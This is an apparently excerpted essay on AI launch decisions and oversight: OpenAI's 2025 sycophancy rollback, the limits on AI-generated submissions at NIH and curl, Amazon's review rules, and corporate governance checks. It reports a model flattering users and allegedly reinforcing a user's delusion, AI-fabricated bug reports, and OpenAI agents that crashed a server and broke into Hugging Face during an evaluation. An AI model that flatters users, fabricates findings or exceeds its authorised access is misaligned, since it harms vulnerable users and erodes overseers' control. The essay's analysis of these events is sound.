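A larger test helps only if the company can recognise the harm. Suppose the old version does the same harm in one conversation in 4,000. By the formula used earlier for colonoscopies, the company needs about 94,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is a small number for OpenAI, but too many for people to read, so software would have to find the harmful ones. If the software catches every harmful conversation but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, false alarms outnumber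 real cases by 20 to 1 for the new version. The company then needs about 2.6 million conversations with each version to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

Some serious problems may be about this rare. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about one in 1,400, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of these users would have been ill anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT harms people. But to find out whether an update makes their condition worse, a company has to look for such users specifically.

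The flattery in April, though, was common enough for users to notice it at once, so rarity does not explain what happened. People in the A/B test had seen it too, and their approval counted in its favour. Testing more users in the same way would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal" users hated the update, but most users may have been content with it, so the complaints alone do not prove that it was a failure. The Model Spec gave OpenAI a better reason to withdraw the update. In the passage Fortune quotes, the assistant's purpose is to help users, "not flatter them". Because OpenAI had written this purpose down, it could reject a change that users liked.

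### What OpenAI promised

In its postmortem, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch if indirect measurements or testers' impressions are bad, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It promised to formally approve a model's behaviour before every launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to stop one. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

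The commitment directly addresses OpenAI's mistake, but OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour or how strong testers' doubts had to be to stop a launch.

OpenAI's later safety reports show that it kept part of the promise. For GPT-5, it reported these sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test messages:

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
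| GPT-5, main version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had not done in April. The main version gave free users sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o did, and paying users 75 per cent less often.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the test scores came from the same method, they are no longer a measure kept out of training, so an outside comparison is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

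In October 2025, OpenAI added tests of how ChatGPT responds to users who are emotionally dependent on it or in mental distress. By September 2026, it was testing these situations in long simulated conversations that change with the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better in these conversations than the previous model. The company had also introduced behaviour tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. It tightened its controls on Astra because of the model's hacking ability and an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The behaviour tests are therefore evidence that OpenAI now blocks models for bad behaviour, but not that it would block one for flattery.

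Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's safety reports whether it has kept its main promise, because it publishes them for models that it launches. They would need to know how many versions testers objected to and what happened to those versions. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, found OpenAI's report on another 2026 model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

### Usage goals and lawsuits

OpenAI still cared about how often people returned. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that aimed to increase daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Quartz reported that in December, as Google's Gemini was catching up, Altman issued a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, including its personalisation features.

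OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the newspaper that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People often do return for that reason, but they also return because they depend on the chatbot, and the return rate counts both. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use it more, but OpenAI still cannot assume that a rise in usage is good for its users.

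State governments have since accused OpenAI of pursuing engagement at users' expense. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature draws people further into using it. Eight more states sued in October 2026, citing the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependence, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Forty-two states have also subpoenaed OpenAI about both subjects, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating with that investigation and took the states' concerns seriously, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports.

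These are accusations, and lawyers choose the facts in a complaint to help their case. Some of the events also took place before the April update. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o spent weeks encouraging a man with bipolar disorder in his belief that he was Jesus Christ, before he attempted suicide in March 2025. It also alleges that OpenAI built the model to maximise engagement. If the allegations are true, the model was already dangerous to some users, and stopping the April launch would not have been enough to protect them.

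### Who can stop a launch, and on what evidence

In April 2025 Turley was overseeing the update while also leading a team that judged its product partly by return rates. Someone in that position will find it hard to reject the version that brings most people back. A company can reduce this conflict by letting testers pause a launch for a fixed time without permission, then having someone who is not responsible for usage figures decide whether to go ahead. That person should write down the reasons for overruling the testers. A chief executive can still override such a rule unless a board or charter protects it. Florida alleges that Altman personally chooses which ChatGPT features go into production.

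Without a time limit on the pause, a tester who dislikes change could delay a useful product indefinitely. A feeling that something is off is a good reason to investigate but a weak reason to cancel months of work, so the pause gives testers time to look for evidence.

For example, they could collect 100 prompts in which people ask for an opinion on their plans, get an answer to each from the old and new versions, and have colleagues pick the more flattering answer without knowing which version wrote it. If the two versions flatter equally, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that the colleagues will pick the new one 60 or more times. If the company's written purpose rules out flattery, such a result would be enough to keep the launch on hold while engineers look for the cause, even though it would not prove that the flattery harms anyone.

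Evidence of this kind should also be broken down by topic, because a low average can include high rates on some topics. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Willison quotes results showing that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of the conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. A rule that stopped any model with an average above 10 per cent would have let this one through. Anthropic was measuring how a model behaved in use rather than applying a rule for stopping a launch, but a company could base such a rule on figures like these.

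### Living with false alarms

Testers will sometimes be wrong, and a company that punishes them for it will soon stop hearing their doubts. How many false alarms it should accept depends on what a delay costs. Suppose a week's pause costs 1 unit, a bad launch costs 20, and a week of investigation finds half of the real problems in time to prevent the damage. If a proportion *p* of the testers' warnings are correct, each pause saves an average of 0.5 × 20 × *p*, or 10*p*, so it is worth its cost when *p* is above 10 per cent. Testers are therefore worth listening to even if only one in six of their warnings is correct.

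The calculation changes if the testers object to every launch. If one launch in twenty is bad, *p* is then 5 per cent, and each pause loses 1 to prevent an average loss of 0.5. The company should therefore record each warning and what the investigation found. It should also record launches that the testers approved but that later went wrong, because testers who never object raise no false alarms.

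A company can make a pause less disruptive by launching fewer changes at a time. If OpenAI had released the April changes one by one, it could have held back the thumbs-up signal and launched the rest. It would also have seen how each new change interacted with the earlier ones. But every release needs its own tests, which takes more of the testers' time.

### When a rollback is enough

A company may not need to hold back a launch that it can undo quickly. Relying on a quick reversal works when the harm shows early, someone is looking for it, a good earlier version is ready, and the people affected recover once the product changes back. If a new script gave callers the wrong opening hours, the tenants' charity could restore the old one overnight. But if bad advice led a tenant to lose their home, changing the script back would not return it, so the charity should hold any doubtful script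 for eviction calls until a lawyer has checked it.

OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, but about four days still passed between the end of the rollout and the return to the old version. At the invented rate of one harmful conversation in 2,000, with 500 million conversations a week, that is roughly 140,000 harmful conversations. Launching to 1 per cent of users first would have reduced the number to about 1,400. Five million people a week would still have been enough to produce complaints, but the company would have needed to pay attention to them as well as to the approval figures.

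Withdrawing a product also gets harder as people become attached to it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI eventually scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it daily, but Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. Some of them objected that the newer model did not understand them in the same way.

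## Limiting automated output that people must review

Testers can investigate a doubtful launch only if they have time. AI can quickly produce a letter, a paper or a change to a program, but someone skilled usually still has to judge whether it is good. An organisation that increases its output can therefore exhaust the people who maintain its quality. Their time and attention are a capability that the organisation gradually loses when they get tired, start skimming or leave.

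### Fifty letters a week

Suppose the tenants' charity has advisers who can check 50 drafted letters a week. If drafts arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, the simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time from a draft's arrival to the end of its check as

T = 1 / (50 − *a*)

T is in weeks, and *a* is the number of drafts that arrive each week.

| Drafts per week | Average time per draft | Average number in the queue |
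|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 weeks | 4 |
| 45 | 0.2 weeks | 9 |
| 48 | 0.5 weeks | 24 |
| 49 | 1 week | 49 |
| 55 | Keeps rising | Grows by 5 a week |

Raising the number of drafts by a fifth, from 40 to 48 a week, makes each one take five times as long to get through review. The advisers look more efficient because they are busy 96 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent, but they have lost most of the spare time they used to catch up after busy days. Above 50 drafts a week, the backlog grows without limit. At 55, it reaches about 260 letters after a year, and a new draft then waits more than five weeks.

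Real advisers would probably start skimming well before that. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers people too inconsistent for such repeated checking. Skimming lets mistakes go out to landlords, and the manager sees no delay because the queue stays short.

The problem gets worse if the share of good drafts falls as volume rises. Suppose 40 drafts arrive each week and half are good, so the advisers find 20 good letters. The charity then doubles the volume to 80, of which 30 per cent, or 24, are good. The advisers have time to read only 50, and if they can't tell in advance which ones to read, they find 15 good letters on average. Fewer good letters reach landlords, even though the software writes more of them.

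Better drafts do not always help either, because advisers may be able to reject a bad letter at a glance but have to read a plausible one to the end. If the average check takes a quarter longer, the advisers' capacity falls from 50 letters a week to 40, and the 40 drafts they used to handle comfortably now leave them no spare capacity.

### Limits on applications, papers and articles

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies on scientists to review applications for research funding. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications a year from any lead researcher. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, which could strain its review process. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, and UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires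 the university's researchers to certify that theirs are original. The cap is much easier to enforce than the ban because NIH only has to count each researcher's applications.

Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications* reports that the cap affects 1.3 per cent of applicants. Suppose those people would each send 10 applications a year without the cap, and everyone else sends an average of 1.5. Limiting them to six would remove about 3 per cent of all applications. This can still matter if reviewers are near their limit. In the charity's queue, cutting 48 drafts by 3 per cent would reduce the average time from 0.5 weeks to about 0.3. But if everyone else sent one more application a year, the total would rise by about 60 per cent, and hardly anyone would break the rule. The cap therefore protects NIH from a few extreme users of AI but not from moderate use by everybody.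 NIH does not seem to have published any measurement of the cap's effect on the quality of reviews.

arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before peer review, limits a type of paper instead. In October 2025 *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that its computer science section would take review articles, which survey other people's work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that many submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule spares arXiv's moderators but moves the checking to the reviewers of journals and conferences, who also have limited time. It may not reduce the number of weak papers online, either. The Stanford Digital Repository responded by inviting Stanford authors to post theirs there.

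Wikipedia's volunteers have made it quicker to reject bad text. In August 2025 the English edition began letting administrators delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that someone had pasted it from a chatbot without reading it. These signs include a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that do not exist. In March 2026 the English edition also prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copy-editing and translation. The deletion rule can catch only careless users, because anyone who reads the text first can remove the signs.

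In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, paused a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after editors objected. The editors were worried about accuracy and the site's reputation, but the extra checking would also have been a problem for volunteers. The English edition has about seven million articles, so even five minutes spent checking each summary would take more than 580,000 hours.

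### How curl stopped paying for bug reports

curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, and it has billions of installations. It used to pay people who reported security flaws in it, an arrangement called a *bug bounty*. In 2025 the project received a growing number of reports in which AI had invented the flaw, sometimes in a function that did not exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the time needed to deal with a report at hours to days.

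Stenberg first tried less drastic remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. A form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February 2026, curl ended the bounty and moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, where it keeps its code.

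Fewer reports came in at first, though some were still junk, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. In March the project returned to HackerOne because GitHub had not worked well enough. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the number of reports then doubled, and the share that the maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities went back up to about 15 or 16 per cent. By October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop*, invented reports had practically disappeared, and every recent report had involved AI to some extent.

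Ending the bounty probably helped, because it removed the financial reason to send junk. But AI tools were also improving, and curl changed platforms twice in two months, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the reward. The improvement didn't relieve the maintainers, because they can't discard accurate reports, which take longer to assess. In May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg saying that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

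In July the curl project accepted no vulnerability reports, though paying customers still received support. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes maintainers who felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and fixing gaps in the documentation. Nobody had to register a curl vulnerability in an emergency that month, although Stenberg admitted he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited.

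The maintainers expected many reports when they reopened, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of them describing a real but minor flaw, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. At May's rate, about 30 reports would have come in during July, so most were either never written or not submitted later. This suggests that many of the usual reports were not urgent to their senders. Someone may also have found a serious flaw in July and kept it to themselves.

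The relief ended in October, when about ten reports a day arrived for part of the month and contributors were submitting many more AI-assisted changes to the code. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, announced that each contributor could have only two proposed changes open at a time, whether or not they used AI. The project also began asking for public reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hoped that more people would then help to assess and fix them. The drawback is that attackers learn about those flaws slightly earlier. Reports of serious flaws stay private, and over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years were less than serious.

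This attempt to find more reviewers, rather than reduce what they had to review, partly worked. Volunteers took up many of the public reports and sent back fixes. But somebody had to check the fixes, and Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* that he was spending more time than usual reviewing other people's code. By 5 December, the project had 19 vulnerabilities to publish with its next release and had postponed a new batch of 25 AI-found reports until after that release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

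### Amazon's outages and its review rules

An employee's AI-assisted work can create unplanned reviewing for colleagues. Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, interviewed an engineer whose teammate said that an AI agent had saved him about a week on a new feature. The engineer checked the code review and found dozens of comments from colleagues about basic mistakes. The reported saving left out the reviewers' hours, which nobody was adding up. Osmonbekov reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, calls such work "slop grenades".

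In March 2026, while Amazon was urging its developers to use AI every week, its shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. One kept customers from checking out for about six hours, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. On 2 March, customers had also seen wrong delivery times, which cost Amazon nearly 120,000 orders. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors, according to a Business Insider report reposted as *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*.

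Journalists who saw internal documents described several new rules:

- Junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times story reposted as *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.
- For 90 days, engineers working on 335 critical systems had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it, as NDTV reported, citing Business Insider.
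- Changes to the most important parts of the shopping site would meet "controlled friction", in the words of Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible.

Amazon denied much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread so widely. It had also blamed misconfigured access, rather than AI, for an interruption to a cloud service in December 2025. After that interruption, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

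Some of these accounts are compatible. A rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviews does not single out people who use AI, and a tool can contribute to an outage without writing any code. Others conflict, since the Financial Times described a senior approval requirement of the kind that Amazon says it did not add. An early version of a document for a meeting about the outages also named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the previous year, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that Amazon has given outsiders no data to check its account. AI may have made outages more common, but the public evidence does not show that it did.

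The two-review rule can be a good idea whatever caused the outages, but a team that can do 50 reviews a week can then approve only 25 changes instead of 50. If each reviewer independently catches 70 per cent of faults, two catch 91 per cent, but they will catch fewer if the second reviewer trusts the first. Unless Amazon moved staff from other work into reviewing, engineers on those systems had to make fewer changes or let them wait, which may have been part of the purpose. Senior approval is a greater burden, because it takes up the time of the people who also train the juniors. Amazon does not seem to have published a comparison of outages before and after the 90 days.

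### Flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

A company's AI can also create review work for people outside the company. Anthropic runs a service that scans important open-source projects for security flaws and sends each project the findings. curl volunteered for these scans, and on 5 November 2026 it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, went through the results:

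| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about, so accepting it without expert review would have made curl less safe. Still, 41 of the 45 reports had found something to fix, and the maintainers had dealt with all but 11 within two weeks. Less active projects would probably take longer. The curl project had also recently narrowed its definition of a vulnerability, which lowers the first number in the table.

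A company that finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them could send each project only as many as it can handle. This is a harder decision than limiting letters or grant applications, because attackers can use similar tools to find a flaw while its report waits. Holding back serious flaws to spare the maintainers would therefore be a mistake, but the case for holding back minor ones is stronger. Stenberg observed that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, and said that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

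The sender can also do more of the work. Several of Anthropic's reports to curl included a proposed fix, but the maintainers usually had to write their own after reading a report they found far too long. A company could use its models to test each fix and shorten each explanation, and count a report as successful only when the maintainers have accepted the fix. That would be a better metric than the number of flaws reported, although it could tempt the company to favour trivial fixes.

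### Choosing how to protect reviewers

| Method | How it helps reviewers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Submitters have to choose their best items | People can open extra accounts |
| Fee or deposit | Junk costs its sender money | Poor submitters may give up |
| Reputation threshold | Reviewers see fewer unknown submitters | Newcomers have no reputation |
| AI-assisted review | Reviewers read fewer bad items | Good items can disappear unseen |

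A cap improves quality only if whoever submits the items can tell which are best. If the charity's software picks 50 of its 80 drafts at random, 30 per cent will still be good, so the advisers will avoid a backlog but still find only 15 good letters. A cap also requires a way to identify each submitter. NIH deals with named scientists at known institutions, but a GitHub user can get around a cap by opening another account.

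A bounty encourages people to submit reports, including careless ones. Suppose a project pays $500 for a real flaw and a careless report has a 2 per cent chance of being accepted. Sending it earns $10 on average, so people will send such reports as long as AI can write them for less. Ending the bounty removes that incentive. The project could also keep the bounty but require a $20 deposit, returned only if the report is accepted. A careless report would then lose its sender $9.60 on average, while a researcher with an even chance of being right would still expect to gain $240. But $20 is a lot of money in some countries, and a reporter who expects no reward has little reason to risk it. Returning the deposit for every report made in good faith would be fairer, but someone would have to decide which reports qualify.

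AI-assisted review can increase capacity a great deal if the software rarely rejects good work, even if it lets through some that is weak. Suppose it screens the charity's 80 drafts each week and passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the rest. The advisers then receive about 44 drafts a week, which they can handle, and nearly 22 of these are good, compared with 15 when they chose at random. The charity loses two or three good drafts a week without knowing which. If the advisers also read two randomly chosen rejects a week, they should find about seven good drafts in a year and would notice if the software got much worse.

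Such a screen is less reliable against people who can test their submissions on the same software first. It also misses any mistake that the software makes both when writing and when checking. curl uses AI to review proposed changes, but a person still approves each one. curl also tells people to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting a long AI-written explanation. This saves the maintainers' time without limiting how much anyone can report.

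### Whether caps shut out newcomers

Any limit can turn away someone with a good idea and no reputation, but how often that happens depends on what the limit counts. A first-time NIH applicant is unlikely to have seven applications ready in one year. The cap could still affect newcomers if a senior researcher close to the limit declines to lead an application with one of them.

curl's limit applies to changes that are open at the same time, so a beginner who finishes one can submit another. By late November 2026 the project had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and five of the newcomers had contributed at least ten changes each. The limit was only a few weeks old by then, so most of the record owes nothing to it. But new contributors were still arriving in early December, and Stenberg thinks many of them had the confidence to try because AI was helping them. A ban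 on AI assistance would probably have kept out more newcomers than the limit did.

arXiv's rule is harder on outsiders. An established professor can wait for a journal's verdict, and a Stanford author has the university's own repository. Someone without a university may have nowhere equally visible to post a survey in the meantime. A reputation threshold has the same fault by design, because people can't earn a reputation until someone reviews their work.

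Having no limit can be just as unfair. Reviewers with more than they can read are likely to turn to names they recognise, so an unknown person's careful report waits behind forty careless ones. An organisation can guard against this by reserving, say, five of its 50 weekly reviews for first-time submitters and drawing lots if more than five apply. It should also record how many first-time submitters succeed before and after it introduces a limit, since those who give up rarely complain.

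## Keeping restraint in place under pressure

An organisation that introduces a limit has to keep deciding not to remove it. Suppose the tenants' charity caps its software at 50 letters a week, the most its advisers can check. The weekly reports show the lost output, because the software could write 200, but they don't show any bad letters the cap prevented. After three quiet years, a new manager cannot tell from the charity's record whether the cap prevented any mistakes.

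The manager may also learn that another helpline applying for the same grant sends four times as many letters. Even people who believe in a limit may drop it if they expect to lose money or customers to a rival without one.

### A game between two firms

Suppose firms A and B sell similar chatbots. Each can either train its chatbot to bring users back more often ("push") or refuse to do so ("hold back"). The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits, in millions of pounds.

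| | B holds back | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 13 |
| A pushes | A 13, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

If B holds back, A earns 13 by pushing and 10 by holding back. If B pushes, A earns 7 by pushing and 5 by holding back. A therefore earns more by pushing, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both push and earn 7 each, although they would earn 10 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

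Restraint can last if it eventually benefits the firm itself, as sending fewer notifications did for Facebook. Suppose holding back eventually adds *g* to a firm's yearly profit. If *g* is more than 3, holding back is more profitable whatever the rival does, and the firm only has to wait for the benefit. If *g* is between 2 and 3, holding back is more profitable only when the rival pushes, so one firm is likely to hold back while the other pushes.

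Customers can also reward restraint. Suppose customers worth *v* would switch from a firm that pushes to one that holds back. If A holds back and B pushes, A then earns 5 + *v* and B earns 13 − *v*. Once *v* is above 3, a firm earns more by holding back whatever the other does. But customers have to be able to tell the firms apart. If B can keep them by advertising restraint it doesn't practise, *v* is zero and A earns 5.

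A rule that binds both firms works if the expected fine for pushing is more than 3. If a regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to be above 30, which is more than two years' profit for a firm that pushes alone. An effective rule would raise each firm's profit from 7 to 10, so a company can sincerely ask for a law while doing what that law would forbid.

Two firms that compete for many years may be able to maintain restraint without a regulator. A can hold back as long as B does, and push permanently once B pushes. If B pushes, it gains 3 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. If B values each year's profit at δ times the previous year's, the later losses are worth 3δ/(1 − δ) today, so B gains nothing overall by pushing when δ is at least 0.5. If A takes two years to notice, B gains 3 twice, and δ has to be at least 0.71. Such agreements are therefore weakest when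 firms can't see what their rivals do, or when each expects one firm to take the market soon.

*OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down, and that Altman and Elon Musk had later backed this. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman then told the Council that OpenAI would slow down and called for global standards. These statements would fit firms that prefer to slow down together rather than alone, but also firms that want credit for restraint without giving anything up.

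A rule that applies to all firms can also hurt some more than others. OpenAI lobbied against California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, in 2025 but argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might help prevent a catastrophe but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Knowing whether a proposed rule would restrict OpenAI's own plans is more informative than knowing OpenAI's motive.

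In the game, firms care only about profit. But a firm whose leaders would give up more than 3 in profit to avoid the harm of pushing will hold back whatever its rival does. Leaders change their minds or leave, so such a firm needs ways to make their concern last.

### Separate judges, written commitments and review dates

To remedy conflicts of interest like the one at OpenAI in April 2025, Niu proposes separating the people who optimise a proxy from those who judge safety, and giving the judges authority to stop a release. The judges should be able to show their independence through a record of releases they delayed or blocked, for example because documentation was missing or a metric had drifted away from the safety goal. Niu has not tested the proposal and doubts that companies under competitive pressure will reliably introduce deliberate delays. Niu thinks regulation and public purchasing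 rules are more likely to bring about such delays.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, has some of this independence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this testimony encouraging but points out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. The testimony is still better evidence than a written policy, because it describes the committee using its power.

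A separate judge can act only on what it knows. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The agents then broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. Its members serve part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

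An organisation can also protect a limit by committing to it in writing before the results arrive, when nobody knows which decision it will make inconvenient. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, sets risk levels in advance. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

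The written level had some effect, since OpenAI paused part of its training and evaluation work as Astra approached it. But the framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI still had not done so when it labelled Astra Critical. OpenAI was therefore choosing the safeguards while preparing to release the model, when the temptation to choose convenient ones is strongest.

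Companies can also make weaker promises when those promises are enforceable. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. The company can be penalised under SB 53 for breaking it. The campaign considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models used outside the company and makes outside advice on evaluations optional. Still, a narrow promise that a regulator can enforce may restrain a company more than a broad one that the company can drop.

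Each limit also needs a reason and a review date. The charity could write, "Our advisers can properly check 50 letters a week. Review on 1 June, or when the team changes." If two more advisers join, that reason no longer holds, and the charity should raise the cap. A manager who just wants better figures for the grant application has to argue that the advisers can properly check more letters, and the charity can test that claim by reviewing a sample of checked letters.

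A review date has little effect if nobody is required to keep it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to a review at least once a year, but in September 2026 the published version was 17 months old and did not reflect the restructuring that had created a separate company almost a year before. The charity should therefore decide what happens if it misses a review. If a cap protects something hard to rebuild, such as the advisers' ability to handle eviction cases, the cap should stay until someone makes the case for removing it. A limit on call routing can lapse, because the charity can quickly restore it.

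### What charters and trusts can stop

Managers can repeal rules they made themselves, so some companies build restraint into their legal structure. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who explains the difference using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought him unsuitable. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered his suitability.

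The public benefit corporation form lets directors hold back but leaves them wide discretion over how to measure public benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added another check.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which let the company restructure in October 2025, gives OpenAI's foundation the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. On safety and security, the company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

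These powers are strong on paper. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. But most of the foundation directors who oversee the company also sit on its board. The memorandum requires the committee's chair and at least one other foundation director to stay off the company's board, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a matching condition. OpenAI met it in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, notes that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now off the company's board, and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not the intent.

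OpenAI's history also shows how hard it can be for a board to use its legal power. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff and many investors objected, Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, so the episode did not test restraint. But a board that wants to stop a profitable model could face the same opposition.

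Anthropic's check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and appoints four of its seven directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

The trust's majority is less secure than it appears. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, a committee of Anthropic's board can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the matter to a staff vote. The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three seats without the agreement of the committee or the staff.

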